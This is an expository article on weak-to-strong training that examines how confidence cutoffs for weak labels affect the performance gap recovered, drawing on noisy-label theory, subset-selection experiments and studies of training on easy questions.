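# Recovered performance in weak-to-strong training as the confidence cutoff for weak labels rises

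## Weak labels, confidence cutoffs and the measure of recovered performance

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one. Some of those answers are wrong, and the stronger model can learn the errors. A common remedy is to give each answer a confidence score and train only on answers that score above a cutoff. Raising the cutoff removes errors, but it also removes training data, and the questions removed tend to be the hard ones. A few research groups have therefore measured how the stronger model's performance changes with the cutoff, comparing it with the performance the same model reaches when trained on correct answers.

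### The three training steps

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup that these measurements use. The team, at OpenAI, ran it on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles and on the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Each task goes through the same steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor. It then answers questions from outside its own training data, and those answers are the weak labels.
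2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

For the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half. They trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the questions in the other, so it could not repeat answers it had already seen.

People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves will sometimes be unable to tell good output from bad. Researchers cannot yet test this situation directly, but they can reproduce the imbalance by having a small model teach a large one. They use tasks with known correct answers, so they can measure how much the poor supervision reduces performance. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why results from this setup may be too optimistic. Future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's large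 models imitate the errors of small ones. Today's pretraining data also includes human-level answers to many of these tasks, which may make the models' abilities unusually easy to bring out.

Later experiments vary the procedure. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, skip the first step and use an "instruct" model as the supervisor, meaning one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions. This saves a training run but also affects how far one can trust the supervisor's confidence.

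### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1, or 100%, means it matches the model trained on correct answers. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on unfiltered labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On reward modelling, their students usually recovered about a tenth.

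In one run by Shi and colleagues, the weak supervisor (Llama 3 8B Instruct) correctly answered 23.8% of the test questions on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The larger Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% after training on correct solutions and 31.4% after training on weak labels above a 60% confidence cutoff. Training on weak labels therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 9.4-point gap, a PGR of 80.85%.

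The same set of runs includes PGR values below 0% and above 100%. At the strictest cutoff, the student scored 22.6%, which is 1.2 points below its supervisor, for a PGR of −12.77%. At the 70% cutoff, it scored 34.4%, for a PGR of 112.77%. A PGR above 100% is possible because the "ceiling" is only the score of one model after one training run on correct answers, which another run can exceed. Filtered weak labels might be better training material than the full set of correct ones, but the student beat the ceiling by only six questions on a 500-question test, so chance is a serious explanation.

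PGR values from different experiments are hard to compare because each is measured relative to its own gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), a student scored 2.7 points below its supervisor on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The gap was 25 points, so the PGR was −10.76%. That is less negative than the −12.77% above, although the loss in accuracy was more than twice as large. PGR is not meaningful if the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) leaves the PGR column blank for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, because the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%.

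The problem mostly disappears within a single experiment, because the weak accuracy and the ceiling are the same for every cutoff. The PGR curve is then the student's accuracy curve, shifted and rescaled, so both peak at the same cutoff.

PGR also doesn't account for what the larger model could do before training, so a high PGR can reflect a student that was already good. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a measure called Recovery, which takes the untrained student's score as the baseline instead of the weak supervisor's. In one of their comparisons, on multiple-choice knowledge questions, the supervisor scored 52.6%, the untrained student 79.4%, the student after training on randomly chosen weak labels 86.0%, and the model trained on correct labels 87.0%. Recovery is 86.8%, while PGR is 97.1%. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 77.9%.

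Performance gap recovered (PGR) remains the usual measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a project from April 2026, two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days.

### Where confidence scores come from

A confidence score is any number used to rank weak labels by how likely they are to be correct. When the supervisor is a classifier, the simplest score is the probability it gives to the label it picks. With two classes, this score ranges from 0.5, when the supervisor gives both labels equal probability, to 1.

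Open-ended questions have no short list of classes, so researchers ask the supervisor several times and measure how much its answers vary. Guo and Yang reword each question, or shuffle the options if it is multiple choice, and compute the entropy of the answers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. In their example, a supervisor answers one question with 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, so the shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and the entropy is about 1.05 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and about 1.61 if all five differed. Low entropy means high confidence, so this filter sets a maximum entropy, while other filters set a minimum confidence.

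Shi and colleagues score each weak label by self-agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. They sample ten worked solutions to each question and use the most common final answer as the weak label. Guo and Yang's five answers would have a self-agreement of 40%, and so would a set in which one answer came up twice and three others once each. Entropy distinguishes these two sets (the second has an entropy of about 1.33) because it also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. Shi and colleagues also get their variation from random sampling on the same question, whereas rewording tests whether the answer depends on how the question is phrased.

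Neither method detects when a supervisor makes the same mistake every time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues try to address this by training a small network to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The network takes the last layer's activations at the final token (word fragment) of the answer and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training it requires questions with known answers. These can come from a different dataset in the same format, but the scores become less reliable when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

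Lang and colleagues use a similar-looking score to estimate whether the strong model can answer a question correctly. When the estimate exceeds 0.8, they replace the weak label with the strong model's own. The threshold determines which model labels a question, and every question stays in training.

### Calibration

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its chance of being right, so that 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out this standard definition and measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, then average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Burns and colleagues found their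 weak labels "typically well-calibrated", but self-agreement is less dependable. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations and found that self-agreement is well calibrated in pretrained models that answer directly, but that instruction training by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can each make it poorly calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also attributes the loss of calibration to the training that follows pretraining. Instruct models that reason step by step, the kind of supervisor Shi and colleagues use, were underconfident on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and overconfident on competition-level problems. The sampling settings in the two studies differ, so the size of the error may differ too, but labels with 60% self-agreement are probably more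 reliable on GSM8K than on MATH.

Calibration is separate from ranking, since lowering every score by a third would change the calibration but not the order of the labels. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration and AUC together still do not determine what share of the selected labels will be correct. On two mathematics datasets, the scores of Uzunoğlu and colleagues had nearly equal AUCs (0.83 and 0.84) and similar calibration errors (0.11 and 0.14), yet 69% of the selected labels were correct on one dataset and 95% on the other. The supervisors were different models, and the problems in the 69% dataset are much harder, so there were presumably fewer correct labels to select.

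### What moves when the cutoff moves

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in the cutoff. For Llama 3 on MATH, Shi and colleagues trained one student at each of eight self-agreement cutoffs, from 30% to 100% in steps of ten points, using the same question pool, models and training recipe. The natural comparison is the unfiltered baseline, a student trained on weak labels with no cutoff.

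Raising the cutoff changes the training set in three ways. Label accuracy, the share of retained labels that are correct, rises if the confidence score predicts correctness. Guo and Yang saw it rise steadily with certainty on all four of their datasets. The number of examples falls, which also reduces the amount of training, since most recipes fix the number of passes through the data. In the MATH experiments of Shi and colleagues, two passes over all 6,000 questions in batches of 128 take about 94 updates of the model. If a cutoff kept a tenth of the questions, two passes would take about nine updates.

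A higher cutoff also changes the mix of questions, because a supervisor's confidence is highest on questions that are easy for it. As Shi and colleagues raised the cutoff, the average difficulty of the retained questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's five-level scale.

A curve of PGR against the cutoff shows only the combined effect of cleaner labels, fewer examples and easier examples. Recovery will peak at an intermediate cutoff if cleaner labels outweigh the losses at low cutoffs but not at high ones. A fall at strict cutoffs looks the same whether the student had too few examples or only easy ones, so telling these causes apart takes extra runs. One could randomly cut the set from a looser cutoff to the size of the strict set, or keep the strict set's questions and replace the weak labels with correct answers.

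### Three ways to choose the examples

An absolute cutoff sets a fixed minimum confidence score, such as the 60% self-agreement rule or the class probability of 0.6 that Shi and colleagues applied to SciQ, a set of science questions. The retained fraction, the share of examples that pass, then depends on the supervisor's scores. When the supervisor is overconfident, many wrong labels pass a cutoff that would exclude them if the scores were calibrated.

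Other experimenters keep a top percentage of the examples, ranked by confidence. Guo and Yang train on the more certain half of the questions, and Burns and colleagues tried the most confident 5% to 20% within each class, which stops one class from crowding out the other. This kind of rule fixes the retained fraction, so the score at the boundary varies from task to task. Only the ranking matters, so poor calibration does no harm. Percentage cutoffs are hard to place on the same axis as score cutoffs, because "the top half" might correspond to a self-agreement of 90% on an easy dataset and 30% on a hard one.

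Under both rules, a stricter setting still means less data. A fixed-volume comparison avoids this by giving every selection rule the same number of examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compare their top-scoring examples with equally many chosen at random or by other confidence scores, and they train their reference model on the same number of correct labels. Filtering usually shrinks the training set, but Guo and Yang keep several answers per question, so their filtered set is larger than the unfiltered baseline's and they also need a size-matched comparison. If a rule does better at equal volume, the amount of data cannot be the reason, but the selected questions may still be easier or cover different topics. A comparison at one volume also gives only a single point, rather than the curve a sweep would produce.

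## Why recovery can peak at a middle cutoff

A stricter cutoff helps only if the gain in label accuracy outweighs the loss of data. A standard result about learning from noisy labels lets us compare the two. Suppose each label on a yes-or-no question has the same probability e of being wrong. Then n of these labels are as useful as roughly n(1 − 2e)² correct ones. This formula is enough to produce a peak at a middle cutoff, and it also gives conditions under which filtering doesn't help.

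### How much a noisy label is worth

The factor (1 − 2e)² goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. They studied a learner that has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Take a rule that gives the wrong answer on a share d of questions. It disagrees with a training label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

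d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

A perfect rule disagrees with the labels at rate e, the fraction of labels that are wrong. A rule that is wrong on 10% of questions disagrees more often, by 10 percentage points if every label is correct, 6 points if 20% of the labels are wrong, and 2 points if 40% are wrong. Random label errors don't change the ranking of the rules, but they shrink the differences between their disagreement rates, which makes the best rule harder to identify.

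Chance variation in an observed rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. To detect a difference half as large, the learner needs four times as many. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the resulting bound. With N candidate rules, the learner finds one with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

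2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

Only the last factor depends on the noise, so two sets of labels have the same guarantee when n(1 − 2e)² is the same for both. At e = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips and this quantity is zero.

The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so a better learner might need fewer. However, *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) derives the same 1/(1 − 2e)² growth for a classifier trained on randomly flipped labels, and a lower bound with the same growth for any classifier. No learner can therefore avoid this growth, at least when the errors are random.

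### Two pools of 10,000 labels

The table applies the formula to two pools of weak labels, ranked by confidence. The accuracies are illustrative, not measured, although Burns and colleagues also compare levels of 60% and 80% in their work on strict cutoffs.

| Labels kept | First pool: accuracy | First pool: worth in correct labels | Second pool: accuracy | Second pool: worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
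| All 10,000 | 80% | 3,600 | 60% | 400 |
| Top 5,000 | 90% | 3,200 | 70% | 800 |
| Top 2,000 | 97% | about 1,770 | 80% | 720 |

Filtering helps only in the second pool, where keeping the top half doubles the value of the training set. Keeping only the top fifth loses some of that gain, so the middle cutoff is the best of the three. In the first pool, each stricter cutoff lowers the training set's value.

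The discarded labels explain the difference. If the top half of the second pool is 70% accurate and the whole pool is 60% accurate, the bottom half must be 50% accurate. Those 5,000 labels are no more accurate than random guesses, so they only add noise to the training data. The bottom half of the first pool is 70% accurate, so it is well worth keeping. The labels in the second pool that pass the looser cutoff but not the stricter one are also worth keeping, since about 63% of them are correct.

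For a large pool, the formula implies that removing a label helps only if its chance of being correct is below the midpoint between 50% and the pool's average accuracy. That midpoint is 65% when the average is 80%, and 55% when the average is 60%. Removing the worst labels raises the average, and the midpoint with it, until the least confident label left is just worth keeping.

Suppose a supervisor is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Its labels are then 75% accurate, and 10,000 of them are worth 2,500 correct ones. The best cutoff, about 67% confidence, keeps two-thirds of the labels. These are 83% accurate and worth about 2,960 correct ones, a gain of 19%, so even an ideal confidence score may not produce a large peak. Any cutoff that keeps less than about 38% of the labels does worse than no cutoff.

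However good the confidence score is, a retained label can't be worth more than one correct label, so keeping fewer than 3,600 labels from the first pool is a loss even if all of them are correct. For the second pool, the limit is 400. Strict cutoffs therefore have little room to help when the supervisor is accurate and much more when it is poor, provided that the poor supervisor's confidence identifies its better labels.

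The size of the pool does not affect these comparisons. If both pools had 1,000 labels, every value would be a tenth as large and the best fraction would stay the same.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that errors fall at random, but a weak supervisor tends to get particular kinds of question wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of question, where the correct answer to both is "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of the questions and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while the second makes up the other 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule, which answers "yes" to everything, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that answers "no" to the first kind and "yes" to the second disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more data will make it choose that rule more reliably.

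Uneven errors alone don't cause this. Diochnos describes Massart noise, in which the error rate varies between examples but always stays below one half, as it might when human experts find some cases harder to label than others. The correct rule then still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. The problem in Angluin and Laird's example comes from questions whose labels are wrong more often than right.

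A weak supervisor can easily get one type of question consistently wrong. If the same trick in a word problem always misleads it, it mislabels 100% of those problems, and a student that recognises the type can learn to make the same mistake. Filtering out these labels helps more than the formula implies, because extra data can't compensate for them. But a cutoff removes them only if the supervisor is unsure about them. If it is confident, a stricter cutoff may raise their share of the training set.

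A second problem is that the formula treats all questions as equally useful. Angluin and Laird's model suits cases where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, noisy process labels them. They warn that if the examples come from a distribution other than the one of interest, the guarantee applies only to the distribution they came from. A confidence cutoff changes the distribution. Shi and colleagues found that the retained MATH questions became easier as the cutoff rose, and a strong student may learn little from a question it could already answer. The formula would value 2,000 correct labels on easy questions as highly as 2,000 on hard ones, whatever the test contains. It therefore overstates the value of strict cutoffs, and the real peak would be at a looser cutoff than it predicts.

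The formula also ranks training sets by value without showing how much accuracy that value adds. In Angluin and Laird's bound, the guaranteed error is proportional to one over the square root of the value. Keeping the top half of the first pool would raise the guaranteed error by only 6%, which an experiment could easily miss. In the second pool, it would cut the guaranteed error by 29%. Extra labels may stop helping a pretrained student even sooner, since it has much of the relevant ability before training begins. After that point, the supervisor's systematic errors matter more than the amount of data, and a cutoff that removes them can help even in the first pool.

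Finally, the calculation assumes two classes. On a ten-option question, labels that are 40% accurate can still be informative. If the errors are evenly spread, each wrong option gets less than 7% of the labels, far fewer than the correct one. The two-class formula can't represent this, and it gives the same value to labels that are 76.2% accurate and labels that are 23.8% accurate, which was the test score of Shi and colleagues' supervisor on MATH. In open-ended tasks, low label accuracy does less harm when the wrong answers vary than when the supervisor keeps making the same mistake.

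These problems shift the peak in different directions. The calculation makes a middle peak plausible, but it doesn't show where the peak will be for a given supervisor and student.

### An earlier measurement with rule-based labels

The same trade-off appeared in experiments before the first weak-to-strong studies. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa, pretrained language models that are small by today's standards, on the combined labels from a set of simple rules. One rule might label a review positive if it contains the word "good", and another negative if it contains "bad". The rules can conflict, or abstain when they don't apply. A "label model" combines their outputs into one weak label per example. The simplest takes a majority vote, and more elaborate ones estimate how far to trust each rule.

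The supervisor here is a set of rules rather than a smaller neural network, but the setup is otherwise similar. Researchers usually trained on every example that received a label. Hunter Lang and colleagues instead ranked the examples and kept the best 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.

#### The cut statistic

Their main ranking method is the cut statistic, which Muhlenbach and colleagues had introduced in 2004 to find mislabelled training examples. It rests on the idea that similar examples should usually have the same label. The calculation has five steps:

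1. Run each example through a pretrained model and take the vector of numbers that the model uses to represent it.
2. Link each example to its 20 nearest neighbours in this space. Give each link a weight of 1/(1 + distance), so that closer neighbours count for more.
3. Call a link "cut" if the two examples have different weak labels, and add up the weights of each example's cut links.
4. Work out what this total would be, on average, if the weak labels were assigned at random in their overall proportions. Subtract that average from the actual total and divide by the standard deviation.
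5. Rank the examples by the resulting score. The lowest scores belong to examples whose neighbours agree with them much more often than chance would predict.

Suppose two labels are equally common and an example has 20 equally distant neighbours. Random labels would produce ten disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. An example with three disagreements would score (3 − 10)/2.2, or about −3.1, and would rank as reliable. If 90% of all examples had the same label as this one, random labels would produce only two disagreements on average. Three disagreements would give a score of about +0.7, slightly worse than chance. The fourth step prevents common labels from looking reliable just because they are common.

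The researchers compared this with ranking examples by the entropy of the label model's class probabilities. Entropy depends only on the rules' outputs, so two reviews that trigger the same rules get the same score even if one is obviously sarcastic. The cut statistic also uses the pretrained model's representation of the example. It doesn't need probabilities, so it suits majority voting, where the share of votes is a poor guide to reliability. For instance, if only one rule applies to a review, the vote is unanimous however bad the rule is.

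Neither method needs correct labels to produce a ranking. However, if the rules mislabel a whole group of similar examples in the same way, neighbouring examples share the same wrong label, and the cut statistic ranks those labels as reliable. The effective-label formula doesn't account for this kind of systematic error either.

#### Label accuracy and final accuracy

Hunter Lang and colleagues plotted label accuracy for all ten fractions but did not list the values. On Yelp reviews, the subsets selected by the cut statistic had more accurate labels than the full set. They were also more accurate than the subsets selected by entropy, for all five label models. The difference was especially clear for majority voting.

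Better labels don't guarantee a better final model, so *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* also plots test accuracy against the fraction of data kept. It does this for two datasets, TREC (sorting questions into six types) and SemEval (identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related), each with two label models. Test accuracy was highest at intermediate fractions. It was lower with all the data, because the labels were less accurate, and lower still at low fractions.

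The researchers attribute the fall at low fractions to overfitting and class imbalance. They ranked all examples together, so a small subset could contain very few examples of some classes. Too little training is a less likely explanation here than in experiments that fix the number of passes through the data, because the settings specify 10,000 training steps, enough to pass through a tenth of TREC more than 300 times.

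The clearest measurement of where a peak falls comes from TREC, with majority voting and RoBERTa. Keeping 40% of the examples gave the best accuracy on held-out validation data, even when the researchers changed the number of neighbours in the cut statistic to 5, 10, 40 or 80. Test accuracy in these runs was between 72.2% and 76.9%, compared with 67.6% when the model trained on all the examples.

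For each combination of dataset, label model and language model in the main results, the researchers picked whichever of the ten fractions scored best on validation examples with correct labels. They then measured accuracy on a separate test set. The results for BERT with majority voting, each averaged over five training runs, show how much the benefit varied.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test accuracy, all labels | Test accuracy, chosen fraction | Change in points |
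|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 20,000 | 78.3% | 81.9% | +3.5 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 30,400 | 86.9% | 89.5% | +2.6 |
| YouTube (spam comments) | 1,586 | 95.1% | 95.6% | +0.5 |
| TREC (question types) | 4,965 | 66.8% | 71.8% | +5.1 |
| SemEval (relations in web text) | 1,749 | 85.2% | 92.5% | +7.3 |
| ChemProt (chemical relations) | 12,861 | 57.4% | 57.5% | 0.0 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 96,000 | 86.6% | 86.3% | −0.3 |

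Choosing a fraction this way improved average accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations. The mean gain across all 70 was 3.65 points, including cases where the best choice was to keep everything. The largest gain was 19 points, on SemEval with a different label model. The researchers tuned the other training settings on the full dataset and reused them for the subsets, so tuning them separately for each subset might have produced larger gains.

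The pattern fits the effective-label calculation only in part. SemEval has one of the smallest training sets and gained the most from discarding data, while AGNews has the largest and gained nothing. This is compatible with the prediction that the best fraction doesn't depend on the size of the pool. But under the same calculation, filtering should also help most where the labels are worst, and ChemProt, where the final model was least accurate, hardly improved. Final accuracy is an imperfect guide to label accuracy, though, and filtering can't help if the ranking doesn't separate good labels from bad ones.

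The quality of the ranking had a large effect on IMDb. When the researchers computed the cut statistic with a version of BERT already trained on a different set of film reviews, the final model reached 87.2%, compared with 81.9% when they used ordinary BERT. The final model began as ordinary BERT in both cases, so the gain came from a better choice of examples. Correcting the labels was less successful on Yelp, where replacing the most suspicious ones with the majority label of their neighbours mostly failed to make the training set more accurate.

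The study does not report PGR, and its main comparison has no model trained on correct labels to serve as a ceiling. Neither omission affects where the curves peak.

#### Choosing the fraction without correct labels

Someone supervising a more capable system might not have a validation set with correct answers. Hunter Lang and colleagues tested how much the method depends on one. Their validation sets averaged over 2,500 examples, and the benefit of filtering was broadly similar when they used only 100 random examples. On TREC with BERT, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 74.5%. With no validation data, the best single choice was to keep 60% of the examples, which gave a median gain of 1.7 points. The 60% figure is less useful for a new task than it looks, because the researchers needed correct labels on all seven datasets to find it.

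The paper also derives a bound on the final model's excess error, which gives the same (1 − 2e)² factor. If a share e of the labels in each of two classes is wrong and the balance between the classes stays fixed, the bound is proportional to 1/((1 − 2e)√n), so it stays constant when n(1 − 2e)² does. The full bound depends on the number of examples in the rarer class, so an unbalanced subset can be less useful than its size suggests.

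This result requires the labelling rules and the final model to use different information about each example. In the researchers' motivating case, chest X-rays, the rules use the radiologist's notes and the final model uses only the image. The researchers assume that, once the true diagnosis is known, the notes provide no further information about the image. Under that assumption, selecting cases with clear notes doesn't select easier images. In weak-to-strong training, however, the supervisor and the student normally receive the same question. A question that is hard for one may well be hard for the other, so the confident labels are likely to be on questions that are easier for both.

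## OpenAI's 2023 test of very strict cutoffs

Burns and colleagues tested confidence filtering in the paper that introduced weak-to-strong training, in an appendix on methods that mostly did not work. They trained strong students on only the most confident 5% to 20% of the weak labels in each class. This helped when the labels were very poor, about 60% correct, but stopped helping once about 70% to 80% were correct. The pattern was the same on language tasks and chess puzzles. Another appendix helps explain it by reporting what a student loses when it trains only on easy questions, even if every label is correct.

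### Why filtering stopped helping

Bad confidence scores are an unlikely explanation. The team found the labels well calibrated, and a calibrated supervisor whose confidence varies is more accurate than average on its most confident answers. The filter therefore probably produced more accurate labels, although the team did not report how accurate they were.

The loss of data is a better explanation. By the effective-label formula, keeping the top 20% can't help once more than about 72% of all labels are correct, even if the filter removes every error. For the top 5%, the limit is about 61%. This roughly matches the team's results on language tasks. Chess fits less well, because each label is a move chosen from perhaps 30 legal ones. A set of moves that is 60% correct is far more informative than equally accurate yes-or-no answers, so filtering should have stopped helping at a lower label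 accuracy.

Soft labels may also have left less for a filter to improve on the language tasks. There, the students learned from the supervisor's class probabilities. If the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 55%, the student's training target was 0.55, so a wrong answer did little harm even without a filter. In chess, the label was the supervisor's most likely move, however unsure the supervisor was. The pattern was the same in both settings, so soft labels can't be the whole explanation.

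### What the team did not report

The published evidence is one short paragraph. Burns and colleagues gave no curve or PGR values for the filter and did not name the datasets or model sizes. It is also unclear whether the 60% and 80% labels came from different tasks or from different supervisors on the same task. A better supervisor produces more accurate labels and is also closer to the student in ability, so the two cases could differ in more than label accuracy.

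The team described no cutoff looser than the top 20%, so its result doesn't rule out a peak at, say, the top half. Later sweeps by Shi and colleagues found large gains at intermediate cutoffs. In the earlier experiments with rule-based labels, the best fraction for TREC was 40%, twice the loosest setting OpenAI described.

Burns and colleagues called these experiments preliminary and wrote that they had not tuned each method optimally and that better tuning might improve the results. Some of the filtered students may have trained too little. The team's standard chess recipe makes five passes over 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, or about 7,800 updates of the model. With only the top 5%, or 2,500 puzzles, the same recipe would make about 390 updates. The team did not report whether it adjusted the recipe.

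### Selecting within each class

Burns and colleagues did not explain why they selected labels separately for each class, but they probably did so to keep the classes balanced. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 questions, half "yes" and half "no", and is usually more confident when it answers "yes". The most confident 5% overall would be 500 labels, and almost all of them might be "yes". A student could fit those labels by answering "yes" to everything, which would score 50% on the team's language tests, since each has equal numbers of both classes. Taking the top 5% of each class instead gives 250 examples of each.

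*Learning from Crowds with Sparse and Imbalanced Annotations* (2021) shows that the problem is real. In that study, a model repeatedly generated extra labels for its own training. Keeping the most confident labels selected mostly the largest class, and test accuracy fell rapidly. Choosing labels at random worked much better, though it also left the classes unbalanced. *CReST* (2021), a method for training on unbalanced data, also takes the most confident labels within each class and keeps a larger share of the rarer classes.

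Balancing the classes can make the filter accept less reliable labels for one class than for the other. For example, the top 5% of "yes" labels might start at a confidence of 0.98 and the top 5% of "no" labels at 0.85. The approach also needs a short list of classes. Burns and colleagues did not explain how they adapted it to chess, where the labels are moves.

### Training on easy questions with correct labels

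A weak supervisor tends to be right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones. Burns and colleagues studied the effect of difficulty alone by training students on easy questions with correct labels.

For the language tasks, the OpenAI team trained models of several sizes on correct labels and recorded which ones got each question right when it was not in their training data. They defined a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided every larger model does too. They measured size by the computing power used in pretraining. For example, if the smallest of four models is right, the second is wrong and the two largest are right, the question's difficulty is the size of the third model. The smallest model's answer doesn't count because it may have been a lucky guess.

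Under this rule, a question can still count as one of the easiest by luck. With two classes, four models guessing independently would all be right on one question in 16.

The team then trained students on all questions up to a given difficulty. They randomly reduced each training set to the number of questions at the lowest difficulty level and tested every student on the same full test set. The runs had the same number of examples and perfectly accurate labels, so they differed only in how hard the training questions were.

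Accuracy generally rose as the team allowed harder questions into the training set. For smaller students, it rose at first and then fell, usually once the set included questions too hard for the student. Larger students often did well even when trained on easy questions. The team plotted these results for a subset of its language tasks but did not list the values.

#### Chess puzzles

Each puzzle on the chess website Lichess has a rating that measures how hard it is for people. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and updates both ratings with Glicko-2, a successor to the Elo system long used to rate chess players. Puzzles that strong players fail to solve get high ratings.

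Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated below a limit of 800, 900, 1000, 1100, 1200 or 1300. Each run used 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, except the run at 800, for which only 25,000 were available. They compared each model with the pretrained model it started from, which was already a strong baseline because its pretraining data included chess games.

Training on easy puzzles improved average accuracy on the full test set. The benefit extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on hard puzzles, rated 2000 or above, the trained models did about as well as the untrained model or slightly worse. A model can therefore improve on average while learning nothing useful for hard questions, and a single accuracy or PGR figure would not show this.

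The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models because they cover the whole sequence of moves in a puzzle, while the models had to find only the first. Puzzles that are easy for people can also be hard for models.

#### Difficulty as judged by GPT-4

Most language datasets have no human difficulty ratings, so the team also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned the comparisons into Elo scores. They trained students on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions, again with correct labels, and tested them on harder ones. The preliminary results were good, perhaps partly because noise in the scores put some hard questions in the "easy" set.

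The team also checked whether GPT-4's difficulty scores matched human ratings and the weak model's confidence. The three agreed better on reasoning tasks such as MATH than on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as difficult, but the extra context could make them easier for small models.

### What this implies for a strict confidence cutoff

The experiments with correct labels show that training on easier examples can reduce accuracy even when nothing else changes. A strict cutoff therefore has a second drawback besides the loss of data. Removing errors can make up for both drawbacks when 40% of the labels are wrong, but there is less to gain when only 20% are wrong, and the drawbacks are just as large.

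The questions that a strict cutoff discards may also be especially useful to a strong student. In the difficulty experiments, harder questions usually kept helping until they were too hard for the student. A strong student can learn from many questions that are too hard for its supervisor, and those questions are the most likely to fall below the cutoff.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Large student models often did well when trained only on easy questions, so the number of examples may matter more than their difficulty. Confidence is also only loosely related to difficulty on some language tasks, so a strict cutoff might discard fewer hard questions there than in mathematics. Burns and colleagues did not publish a run that separates the effect of having fewer examples from the effect of having easier ones.

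### Later experiments on difficulty

Experiments on open models disagree about how much easy training data costs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They measured how much of the benefit of training on hard questions a model gets from easy ones, with correct labels in both cases:

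(accuracy after easy training − untrained accuracy) / (accuracy after hard training − untrained accuracy)

All three accuracies are for hard test questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the difference in difficulty was very large. On college science and mathematics questions, for example, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. For both figures, the model saw ten example questions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Ten examples probably bring out what a model already knows more than they teach it anything new.

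Hase and colleagues also tested the trade-off that a confidence cutoff makes between cleaner labels and harder questions. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 2 70B, using either high-school or college questions, and made the college labels wrong twice as often. Training on high-school questions gave better accuracy on college questions once 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong. Cleaner labels can therefore outweigh the loss of difficulty. In OpenAI's test, filtering had stopped helping by the time 20% of the labels were wrong, but that filter also discarded at least four-fifths of the data. This is some evidence that having fewer examples was a larger problem than having easier ones.

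Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion about easy data. They estimated difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets, using a standard model from educational testing. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

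1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

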